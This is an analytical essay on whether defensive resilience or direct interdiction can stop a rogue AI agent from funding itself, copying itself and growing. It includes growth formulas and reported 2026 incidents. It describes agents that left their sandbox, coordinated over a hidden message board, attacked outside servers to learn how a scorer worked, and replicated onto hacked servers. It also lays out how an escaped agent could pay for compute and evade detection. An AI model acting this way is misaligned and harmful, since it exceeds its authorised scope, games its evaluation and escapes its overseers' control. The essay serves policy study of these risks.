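# Can resilience alone stop a rogue AI from accumulating money, computing power and copies of itself?

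## What resilience and interdiction mean, and what a rogue AI needs to keep running

A rogue AI is an AI agent that acts outside the control of any developer, operator or owner. An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take many actions in a row, such as running programs, browsing the web or sending payments, without a person approving each one. AI safety researchers have warned for years that an agent might escape control, obtain money and computing power, and use them to run more copies of itself. Newspapers began covering the subject in 2026, after two AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations during tests.

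Resilience means the measures that potential victims of a rogue AI take on their own systems so that attacks fail, do less harm or leave damage that can be repaired quickly. For example, a hospital can patch its software, keep backups and wipe infected machines. Interdiction means action against the AI itself or its supplies, such as shutting down the machines it runs on, freezing its money or refusing it computing power.

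People disagree about whether resilience is enough without interdiction. Resilience is appealing because every owner can start on it today and nobody has to find the agent first, but it leaves the agent running. If an undisturbed agent can earn money, copy itself and improve, the attacks that the defences must absorb will keep getting larger, though they may not if its growth stalls for some ordinary reason. Much therefore depends on what a rogue AI needs to keep running.

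### Where the line runs

Whether an action counts as resilience or interdiction depends on who takes it and what they act on. An owner who cleans an infected server is practising resilience, even though the cleaning deletes a copy of the agent, because the server is their own. If the police seize a server that the agent has rented, that is interdiction. The same company can do both. A cloud provider (a firm that rents out computers over the internet) practises resilience when it fixes a hole in its login page, and interdiction when it closes the account of a paying customer that turns out to be an agent. For a bank, making customers harder to defraud is resilience, and freezing the account that holds the proceeds is interdiction.

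Some cases are harder to classify. If a government agency deletes the agent from thousands of private computers whose owners never noticed the infection, each machine ends up exactly as it would have if its owner had cleaned it. This is still interdiction, because the agency is going after the agent without being a potential victim itself, and it needs a legal power that the owner would not.

The distinction also reflects a difference in owners' motives. Resilience can rely on the self-interest of a hijacked machine's owner, who wants the intruder gone. But a provider that rents machines to a rogue AI earns money from it, so somebody has to persuade or compel the provider to turn that money away.

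### What a running agent consists of

The core of an agent is its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone with the file and enough compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips called GPUs) can run the model. A small model with 9 billion numbers, at two bytes each, takes up about 18 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary memory stick. The strongest models are far larger and need many data-centre chips working together.

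On its own, a model only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a much smaller program around it, often called a harness or scaffold, that passes its output to tools, feeds back the results and stores notes. It also needs chips, and the electricity, cooling and network connection that keep them working. These normally come with the machine, whether the agent rents it or breaks into it. An agent that deals with the outside world also needs accounts for cloud services, e-mail and holding money.

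Once the agent has the weights and the harness, keeping them costs almost nothing, but each running copy needs a machine, which costs money every hour. If a machine fast enough to run the model costs *c* per hour, and the agent brings in *w* per hour by work, fraud or theft, it can run indefinitely as long as *w* averages at least *c*. It can put anything it earns above *c* towards a second machine. If *w* falls short, the agent draws on its savings *S* and stops after *S* / (*c* − *w*) hours. With invented figures, an agent that pays $10 an hour, takes in $6 and holds $400 has 100 hours left.

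A rogue AI doesn't pay rent or electricity for machines it hijacks, but their owners may remove it at any time. To keep running, it has to take over new machines at least as fast as owners remove it from old ones.

In Ortutay's *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report, Anthony Aguirre says an agent could arrange to run on an outside provider's hardware. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies. Nobody would unplug the agent, he says, either because it was paying its bills or because whoever was paying did not know it was there. It could then break into more hardware or look for money, such as Bitcoin.

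John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls this completely unrealistic for now in the same report, because the smartest current models need massive data centres just to run and few places in the world could host them. Three weeks later, two Anthropic researchers suggested in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across devices like smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. The two claims are compatible because they concern different models. Small models can run on cheap hardware almost anywhere but are much less capable than top models, which need data centres whose owners can be contacted. For now, it is hard to see how an agent could be both very capable and easy to house.

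### Four events that news reports run together

People now use "rogue AI" and "broke out of containment" for many different events, and Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, complains that they talk past each other as a result. Sourbut sorts the activity into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, as human criminals do every day. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment in which a developer has confined the agent. An AI can do either without the other. In July, the news site Common Dreams reported that three Anthropic models got into three outside organisations after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. Because of that connection, the models did not have to break out first. Insider infiltration, where the AI works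 from within an organisation, raises rather different problems because the organisation itself supplies the machines.

Full escape is the type that matters for growth, and it has two parts. The first is copying the weights out, so that the model can run on hardware its developer does not control. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* treats this as one of two main routes to a rogue deployment, and adds that further training could then strip out the model's safety training. The second part of escape is sustaining itself, which means meeting the hourly budget for months without help. A model that copies out its weights could still fall short of the budget within a day. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, only has to meet the budget.

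Breaking in, breaking out, copying the weights out, and sustaining itself are four distinct things a rogue AI might do. A population of rogue agents can grow only if its members can sustain themselves.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best documented case took place in July 2026 and involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. It also let in three outside researchers for six days. Two were from METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, and one was from Redwood Research. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

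OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. The main model was an unreleased research model, which OpenAI ran without the safeguards in its public products to see the model's full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

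In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet. The store crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the notes. The managers handling the crash had not understood what the notes were. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. Over the next few days, Wijk and colleagues found, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board, and about 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 10 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, reached limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

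The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked. They had already figured out how to generate the answers to their tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

Many agents stopped on 12 July because their test runs ended, though the investigators could not establish why the runs ended. From 13 July, others returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the runs, and it later quarantined the research model's weights. The alert came eleven days after the July break-out and nearly ten weeks after the first request for help on the message board in May.

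Hugging Face could change its exposed credentials, which is an example of resilience. Stopping the runs was an action against the agents themselves. It was unusually easy because OpenAI controlled the machines and only had to notice what was happening. The incident did not produce a self-sustaining population of agents. The agents had stolen credentials and footholds on other companies' servers, but OpenAI was still paying to run them, and each agent stopped when its run ended.

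### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Several critics think the label "rogue" is wrong. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents had done what they were trained to do and that sandbox security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the episode negligence. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, makes a similar charge against companies that give an agent hacking tools and let it run for days unwatched. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word another anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hinders understanding.

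The critics have a strong case on security. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The critics are also right that people set the goal of passing the test, but nobody had asked the agents to pass it by joining an attack. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that joined despite recognising that the attack fell outside their task, and in one reasoning trace that OpenAI published, an agent calls the action "arguably unauthorized". Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* sensibly divides the responsibility between the humans who defined the objective and the agents that improvised the rest.

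Under the strict definition, the Hugging Face agents were not rogue, because OpenAI could switch them off and did. The source of an agent's goal does not determine whether it is rogue. If somebody tells an agent to make money and then loses the password to it, and the agent pays for its own machines, it is just as hard to stop as one that came up with the plan itself.

The negligence charge does matter for prevention. If careless testing causes these incidents, better sandboxes would make accidents at the large laboratories rarer, but they would do little to stop people who release agents on purpose. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Axios, expects attackers to deploy collectives like this one deliberately, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

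### What has happened by December 2026

Agents have broken into computer systems several times. Besides the Anthropic and Hugging Face cases, Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that models being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to trick people into inserting malware into an open-source software project. Willison (2026) collects cases in which a laboratory's test turned into a real attack, and had 20 posts on the subject by October. Not all are alarming; in one, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website.

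Agents have also broken out, and the clearest example is the Hugging Face incident. There is no public report of the other two events, which are an AI taking a developer's private weights out into the world and an agent covering its own costs there. On 9 October, Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical. However, models have copied themselves in experiments, and researchers in Toronto have built a self-spreading program.

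That absence is strong evidence only if detection is good. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argued in early December that the ability to notice a loss of control has fallen behind what the models can do, and OpenAI's experience that summer supports this. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the company connected its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended. Those agents were numerous and active enough to crash a server. A single copy that rented a machine, paid on time and attacked nobody would set off far fewer alarms. It would probably have to be a small model, though, because it is difficult to rent a data centre's worth of chips without anyone asking who the customer is.

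## The view that growth makes interdiction unavoidable

A single copy of a small model that pays for its computing power and attacks nobody does very little harm. People who think somebody will have to act against it anyway are usually worried about growth. A copy with money to spare can pay for a second, two can pay for four, and a population that was too small to notice becomes large without any copy doing anything new.

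The argument runs as follows:

1. If nobody acts against a rogue AI, its resources (money, machines and running copies) grow by a roughly constant percentage each month.
2. Resilience lowers the harm that each unit of those resources does.
3. Resilience does not lower the rate at which the resources grow.
4. So the harm eventually passes any level one cares to name, unless somebody removes resources from the agent.

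None of this requires the AI to be smarter than people. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems with roughly human abilities could still come to "out-number and out-resource humans". But that essay concerns many AIs acting together, and a single escaped agent would have to build up its numbers from one copy.

### How much time resilience buys

A few symbols make the argument easier to check. Let N be the number of running copies and h the harm that an average copy does in a month. Then

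monthly harm = h × N

Resilience affects h. If N starts at N₀ and grows at a rate g per month, it reaches N₀ × e^(gt) after t months and doubles every 0.69 / g months. The growth rate g depends on what the agent earns and what its machines cost.

Suppose that society can put up with a certain amount of harm per month and no more. If better defences divide h by a factor k, the agent needs k times as many copies to do that much harm. Getting there takes log₂(k) extra doublings, so

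delay = log₂(k) × doubling time

A tenfold cut in h is equivalent to about 3.3 doublings (log₂(10)). Those take about 10 months if the agent doubles every 3 months, and about 40 months if it doubles every 12.

| Cut in harm per copy | Delay at a 3-month doubling time | Delay at a 12-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 12 months |
| 10-fold | 10 months | 40 months |
| 100-fold | 20 months | 80 months |
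| 1,000-fold | 30 months | 120 months |

Each further tenfold cut in the share of attacks that succeed adds the same delay as the one before, although it is probably harder to achieve. For example, defenders who stopped nine attacks in ten would then have to stop ninety-nine in a hundred.

The value of the delay depends on what people can do in that time. According to Ortutay, schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software and build defences. Ten months is too short for that, but forty months might be enough. So the same tenfold improvement could help a great deal against a slow-growing agent but hardly at all against a fast-growing one.

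Resilience also reduces harm as well as delaying it. A tenfold cut in h reduces the harm on any given date to a tenth of what it would have been. If the police are going to shut the agent down in two years, that cut would spare its victims nine tenths of the damage until then. The growth argument therefore counts against relying on resilience alone, but not against building strong defences.

The same arithmetic limits interdiction. A raid that removes 90% of the copies divides N by ten. Since harm is h × N, the raid delays harm by as much as dividing h by ten would, which is 10 months at the faster growth rate. To do more than delay harm, interdiction has to remove every copy or keep removing copies at least as fast as the remaining ones replace them. Anyone who thinks interdiction is unavoidable is therefore committed to something harder than a single successful raid.

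The formula simplifies by making harm proportional to the number of copies, but the thousandth copy may well attack victims that the others have already robbed. If harm rises only with the square root of N, a tenfold cut in h offsets 6.6 doublings of N instead of 3.3, which takes 20 months at the faster rate. That doubles the delay but doesn't make it permanent. Copies that cooperate well, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did, could make harm rise faster than N and shorten the delay.

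### When the conclusion fails

Total harm stops rising if the harm per copy, h, falls as fast as the number of copies, N, grows. Against an agent that doubles every 3 months, defenders would have to cut h to a tenth every 10 months. After 30 months, h would have to be a thousandth of its starting value. Against an agent that doubles once a year, halving h once a year is enough.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a reason to think defenders could keep up. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) replies to a widely read scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, and points out that defenders would have fast-advancing AI too. If the world's strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. The sensors, lamps and filters would protect against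 disease, but the same reasoning applies to software.

This seems right about what defenders could do, but I am less convinced that they would do it in time. Buterin concedes that people in 2025 are "slow and lazy" and that many government services still run on paper. An attacker also chooses its victims. In the formula, h is the harm per copy among the targets the agent picks, so it may fall only as fast as the slowest hospitals improve, however secure the best banks become.

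The conclusion also fails if N has a low ceiling. Suppose, using invented figures, that each copy does $1,000 of harm a month and society can bear $10 million a month. The agent needs 10,000 copies to reach that limit, or 100,000 after a tenfold cut in h. If it runs out of machines, customers or victims at 50,000 copies, resilience alone keeps the harm below the limit permanently, without any interdiction. The growth argument therefore depends on growth lasting long enough, as well as being fast.

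Resilience can reduce part of the agent's income, so the premise most open to attack is that resilience leaves the growth rate unchanged. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon et al., 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns of a sustained loss of control over such agents. It mentions fraud, the exploitation of cloud infrastructure and cryptojacking (secretly using other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency) as ways the agents could pay for themselves. All of these have victims who want them to stop. When an owner cleans a hijacked server, N falls by one. When a bank blocks a fraudulent transfer, the agent has less to spend on its next machine.

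The effect could be large. An agent might pay $10 an hour for its machine and take in $12, half from fraud and half from honest programming work. It saves $2 an hour and can grow. If banks and their customers learn to stop the fraud, it loses $4 an hour and shuts down when its savings run out, even if nobody finds it, freezes its account or knows it exists.

### Income that has no victim

Defenders of the growth argument can answer that resilience only works where there is a victim. A customer who pays the agent for a program and gets one that works has nothing to patch, and a cloud provider that rents it a machine at the advertised price has no intruder to evict. In the example, the agent only has to raise its honest earnings from $6 to more than $10 an hour, or find a machine that costs less than $6 an hour. It would then keep growing even if every other computer in the world were perfectly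 secure. Only interdiction could stop it, with the people who sell to it or hire it refusing its money or its work.

This is the growth camp's best reply, and it fits the case Aguirre described to Ortutay, where nobody unplugs the agent because it is paying its bills. But resilience can still help against growth. If honest work covers the agent's costs with a little to spare, removing everything it gets from attacks might stretch its doubling time from 3 months to 12, though it would still be growing. Growth would then take 40 months instead of 10 to cancel out a tenfold cut in h, so the same defensive effort would both reduce h and make that reduction last longer.

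The reply depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the agent can earn more than its costs through honest work while competing with legal AI services that sell the same work, which is an open empirical question. The second is that the agent turns harmful at some point. An agent that lives entirely on honest work has an h close to zero, so h times N stays close to zero even when N is large. Someone who wants to shut it down has to argue that it will later use its resources for attacks, or that the risk is too great to accept.

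If an AI population grew peacefully and then began to attack, defenders would be worse off than after years of open attacks. They normally learn from small attacks and fix the weaknesses those attacks expose, but they would have had no practice against this population before facing it at full size. The absence of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a growing agent is safe.

### The warnings from Anthropic and Palisade

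The best-known warning comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he imagines a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, equally misaligned but more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such agents might be able to seize the whole internet and hold it with a "persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to increase if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

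This resembles the growth argument, but Amodei expects the damage to rise because models will get better, whereas the growth argument is about an agent that reinvests what it earns. In the symbols above, better models mainly raise h. Defenders would then be trying to lower h while each new generation of models raised it. An agent already at large would benefit only if it could get a newer model's weights or improve its own.

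Resilience can also shrink a botnet, because the computers in it belong to other people, who want them back. Amodei's scenario is therefore weaker support for the claim that interdiction is unavoidable than one might expect from its scale. An agent that quietly rents its machines would be harder to counter through resilience, even though it would cause far less alarm.

*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that experts disagree about whether the botnet is feasible at all. Thickstun told Ortutay that an internet takeover was unlikely anytime soon, and said the fear would feel more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that one of these models could replicate itself on other systems. If a model could do that, he said, people might shut it down in one place only to see it pop up in Russia, out of reach.

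Some evidence of that kind already existed. In May, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, open-weight models broke into test servers and installed working copies of themselves, and some of those copies then did the same to other servers. These results don't resolve Thickstun's doubt, which was about the smartest models, because those need far more hardware. The researchers had also planted the security holes. An expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* knew of nobody who had done this outside a test environment with a locally run language model.

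In the Palisade paper, Air and colleagues write that once an agent has left the infrastructure it started on and begun to replicate, "there is no single off switch". The copies form a growing population, spread over many places, that nobody owns and nobody can easily shut down. Air and colleagues also write that every copy must be disabled. The example of the raid shows why, since a surviving tenth of the population can restore the whole within a few doublings.

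Air and colleagues note that each replication in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. If the number of copies doubled every hour, the delay formula would be almost irrelevant, because a tenfold cut in harm would delay it by only a little over three hours, and a single copy would become a million in under a day. No real agent could keep that up, because it would run out of suitable machines. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to be finding servers that have the right chips and are also open to attack. With growth that fast, the outcome would depend almost entirely on the ceiling on the number of copies.

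### Interdiction and prevention are different conclusions

Someone can accept every premise of the growth argument and still not want to rely on interdiction, because if a spreading population is so hard to remove, the best time to act is before there is one. Prevention means stopping a rogue AI from coming into existence, for example by training models more carefully, guarding their weights or slowing their development. Interdiction starts once an agent is loose. The two policies need different laws and organisations.

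Amodei argues for prevention. His September essay proposes that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. None of these steps would switch off an agent that had already escaped. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems building their own successors. He also writes that well-directed AI is likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or used maliciously, a view close to Buterin's.

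More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter with a similar aim. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. Pacing, too, is a policy for the period before an AI escapes. It could help resilience by giving hospitals and water companies more time to prepare.

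Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, come closer to arguing for interdiction. They discuss autonomous software agents that states may build to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, and that could then escape their makers' control. They argue that these agents could go on replicating, whereas an autonomous drone that goes rogue soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. They recommend three separate kinds of measures: preventing such agents from spreading to reckless users, developing ways to degrade or disable one that has gone rogue, and making infrastructure resilient "to limit the damage".

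Dubber and Lazar do not think prevention can be enough. Offensive software is cheap to make and easy to deny, they argue, and an international ban would probably not stop secret experiments by rogue states or criminals. They are not confident about interdiction either. Defenders would have to find every fragment of the agent, and with billions of potentially vulnerable devices online, they might never be certain that they had. If so, defenders would realistically have to keep removing it with no clear end date. Dubber and Lazar also recommend dividing critical networks into separate segments, so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the next. This counts as resilience under the definition used here, but it slows the agent's spread as well as limiting the damage, which is further evidence that resilience affects growth.

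Seth Herd, a writer on AI alignment, draws a much more drastic conclusion in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*. Herd worries that many groups will each have their own artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. In Herd's account, whoever attacks first probably wins, by hiding and improving "at a fast exponential rate". Herd therefore expects the first groups that control an AGI to attempt a "pivotal act", a decisive move to stop others from getting one, even if the move is risky. This takes the growth premise further than the numbered argument does, because the hidden AI gains intelligence and offensive ability as well as resources. The target also changes, because the first group would be using force preventively against rivals who may have done nothing yet.

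Prevention by agreement is much less dangerous than that, but limits on future training can't recall models that people have already downloaded. The models that copied themselves in Palisade's experiments are open-weight, and as better open-weight models become available, an agent could start from one of them even if every large laboratory kept to the agreement. Anyone who relies on prevention therefore still needs a plan in case it fails.

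If N is growing, waiting to see whether resilience fails leaves more copies to remove. If an agent had 100 copies and that number doubled every three months, it would have about 1,600 after a year and more than 25,000 after two. By the time the harm is obvious enough to win political support for action, the gentler forms of interdiction may no longer work. The extreme forms, such as shutting down the internet or damaging electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, all have "significant limitations and risks", according to Michael Vermeer's assessment for RAND, an American research organisation.

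## The view that resilience is enough

Shutting down part of the internet to stop a rogue AI would hurt the hospitals and water companies that everyone wants to protect. Several researchers would rather put the effort into making such organisations hard to attack. A stronger version of this view, which none of them argues for, is that nobody needs to hunt the agent, because good enough defences would keep its harm tolerable and leave it too poor to grow.

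The leading advocates of resilience write mostly about other dangers, such as criminals who use AI or rivalry between states. None of them claims that resilience alone would stop an AI agent that pays for its own machines, so anyone making that case has to borrow from their arguments about those other dangers.

### What the advocates have in mind

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, come closest to the view that resilience is enough. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity, and recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. It contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people and companies can get powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or prohibiting open-weight models.

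They briefly mention that an agent might "escape" and copy itself. They class this as misalignment, meaning an AI acting against its developer's or user's intent, and answer that the main defence lies outside the model, in hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity. They then discuss AIs that take commands too literally, or that behave well only until they have enough power. They don't consider how an escaped agent would fund itself or what would happen if it kept growing.

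In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation, STABL. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central, but as one part of "a broad portfolio of defenses". They don't want to depend on controlling models, largely because they expect highly capable ones to stay widely available. The four theses that sum up their worldview do not mention self-sustaining agents.

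*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed scheme. It divides measures into avoidance, defence and remedy, and illustrates them with a criminal who uses AI to write phishing e-mails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). For a company, avoidance could mean making employees' contact details harder to find, defence could mean training employees to spot the e-mails, and remedy could mean keeping some false documents on its servers so that a thief who gets in learns less.

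Bernardi and colleagues present all this as a complement to controls on AI models. Their example of losing control is a society that gradually hands important decisions to AI, so they don't discuss self-sustaining agents either. Their categories are also wider than resilience as defined here, because they include measures that would be interdiction if used against a rogue agent. Avoidance can include limiting an AI system's access to key resources, and remedy can include government agencies taking power away from harmful AI decision-makers.

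RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. It recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled military forces. Its abstract is about conflict between states and does not mention rogue agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, describes four runs of an exercise in which people playing senior US security officials had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. The attack was built into the scenario, so the exercise couldn't show whether earlier resilience would have made a response unnecessary.

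Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University argues more strongly for resilience than anyone else who addresses rogue AI directly. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, favours resilience because it is politically achievable and can start immediately. But the plan also includes containment, which cuts off the data centres, networks and power the AI depends on, and then "threat neutralization", which eliminates the AI before anyone restores those systems.

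### Making attacks unprofitable

An agent gets less money and fewer machines from hardened targets, so resilience could keep it from growing as well as limit the harm it does. This works better than the growth argument suggests, because attacks become unprofitable well before they stop succeeding.

Suppose each attempt costs the agent *a* in computing time and succeeds with probability *p*, and a success brings in *v*. Attacks make money only if

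*p* × *v* > *a*

In an invented example, each attempt costs the agent $5 and each success brings in $1,000, so it breaks even when one attempt in 200 succeeds. If 2% succeed, it makes an average of $15 per attempt. If defenders cut the success rate to 0.4%, it loses an average of $1 per attempt and has no reason to continue. In the growth argument, only about 2.3 doublings in the number of copies would cancel out a fivefold cut in harm per copy.

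The advocates describe defences that could deprive a rogue AI of resources, but they present them as protection for victims and do not claim they would have this effect. Against phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend e-mail filters, browser warnings, security features in operating systems and staff training. None of these acts against the AI that writes the e-mails. Bernardi and colleagues come a little closer to that when they suggest making harmful uses more costly than the alternatives.

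But the break-even point depends on the cost of an attempt. If cheaper computing cut that cost from $5 to $0.50, one success in 2,000 would be enough to break even, and defenders would have to improve tenfold to maintain the same level of protection. An agent running on hijacked machines pays no rent, so it gives up only whatever else it could have done with the time.

Defences are also uneven. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), another Knight Institute essay, concedes that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended and will be at real risk. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky's *Load-Bearing* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, warns that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it.

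Weak security at places like schools, hospitals and power grids matters more for the harm an agent could do than for its income. An attack on a power grid could hurt millions of people but would earn the agent nothing unless the operator paid a ransom, and a small school has little worth stealing. To keep an agent from gaining resources, defenders mainly have to protect the organisations that hold the money and chips, such as banks, payment companies and cloud providers. Those organisations can afford good security and lose money when it fails. So resilience could plausibly cut off much of an agent's criminal income while many hospitals were still easy to attack.

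### Defenders improve too

Harm can fall even while its source multiplies. Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags and crumple zones made crashes less deadly, and road-safety campaigns changed how people behaved. In the growth argument's terms, *h* fell faster than *N* rose.

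The example is encouraging, but the same list of causes includes enforcing speed limits, which acts on drivers and so is closer to interdiction. Also, a rogue AI would look for the least protected victims, whereas cars don't seek out people without seat belts.

Computer security is a closer comparison. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the internet brought worms, which spread from computer to computer and caused billions of dollars in damage. Society responded with safer browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and bug bounties (payments to people who report security flaws), without restricting access to computers. Automated tools have been better than people at finding flaws for years, and they are free to download. Attackers can use them too, but defenders have better access to their own systems and can fix the flaws they find.

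AI may continue that pattern. Google has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments encourage AI companies to give defenders access to powerful models, since widely available ones may lag behind the best. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, that lag is a few months at most. A rogue agent built on an open-weight model would usually be less capable than the best models defenders could use with such access.

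Defenders also start with far more computing power, and the lawful economy keeps adding to it. But a head start alone only delays the point at which the agent catches up. If defenders had a million times as much compute as the agent and their stock stood still, the agent would catch up after 20 doublings, or five years at a doubling time of three months. To stay ahead permanently, defenders must either increase their compute as fast as the agent does or rely on something that slows the agent down.

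Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory of how technology spreads creates a harder problem for this argument. They expect AI to change the economy over decades because organisations adapt slowly. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. In the later essay they acknowledge that an attacker can skip this slow process and do harm straight away. But a hospital with an excellent tool for finding holes in its network still has to go through it, because it needs someone to run the tool, money for the repairs and a time when it can take equipment offline.

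Governments may not speed this up much. Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government isn't known for doing these things well. The best reply is that some hardening doesn't depend on thousands of separate organisations. When the maker of a browser or an operating system fixes a flaw, it can send the fix to all its users at once. This helps ordinary computers more than old hospital equipment or specialised machinery in a water plant.

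The early worms also show why a temporary advantage for attackers matters. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a brief period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders eventually caught up. Unlike those teenagers, a rogue AI might use such a period to accumulate money and make copies of itself.

### Defending without finding the attacker

Unlike interdiction, resilience doesn't require anyone to find the agent first. A patch closes a security hole to every attacker, whether a criminal gang, a foreign government or a rogue AI, and whoever installs it needn't know which of them will attack. One of Kapoor and Narayanan's main points is that resilience improves society's response to harm regardless of when or where it occurs.

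In the Hugging Face incident, changing the stolen credentials could have locked the agents out before OpenAI realised they were its own. A quieter agent might stay unidentified for much longer.

Resilience is worth having even if no rogue AI ever appears. A hospital with good backups can also recover from an attack by human criminals or a fire in its server room. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when experts disagree as deeply as they do about AI, governments should prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Patching and backups easily meet that standard. A paper published by RAND suggests that resilience to AI incidents could also give companies and countries a competitive advantage.

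Some of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience are riskier. They favour open model releases and a variety of competing regulators because they worry about concentrated power, but they admit that these measures might make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, harder to control. Open models would also give a rogue agent of modest ability better weights to run on. Someone could reasonably support the patches and backups without supporting the open releases.

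A society that relied on resilience alone would not look for the attacker, so it would have to decide how much defence was enough without knowing how large the threat was. An organisation can count the attacks on its own network, but that doesn't tell it how many copies of the AI are running elsewhere or how much money they have saved. Finding out would take much of the detective work that interdiction requires.

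### What interdiction costs

Even for people who could find the agent, going after it might do more damage than leaving it alone. One danger is shutting down innocent customers by mistake. Suppose a cloud provider has a million customers, and 100 of them are rogue agents. Its test catches 99% of the agents but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The provider would flag 99 agents and about 10,000 innocent customers, some of whom might be running a clinic or a payroll. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever agents are rare. Checking each case more carefully would reduce the errors, but the provider would have to collect more information about what people do with the computers they rent.

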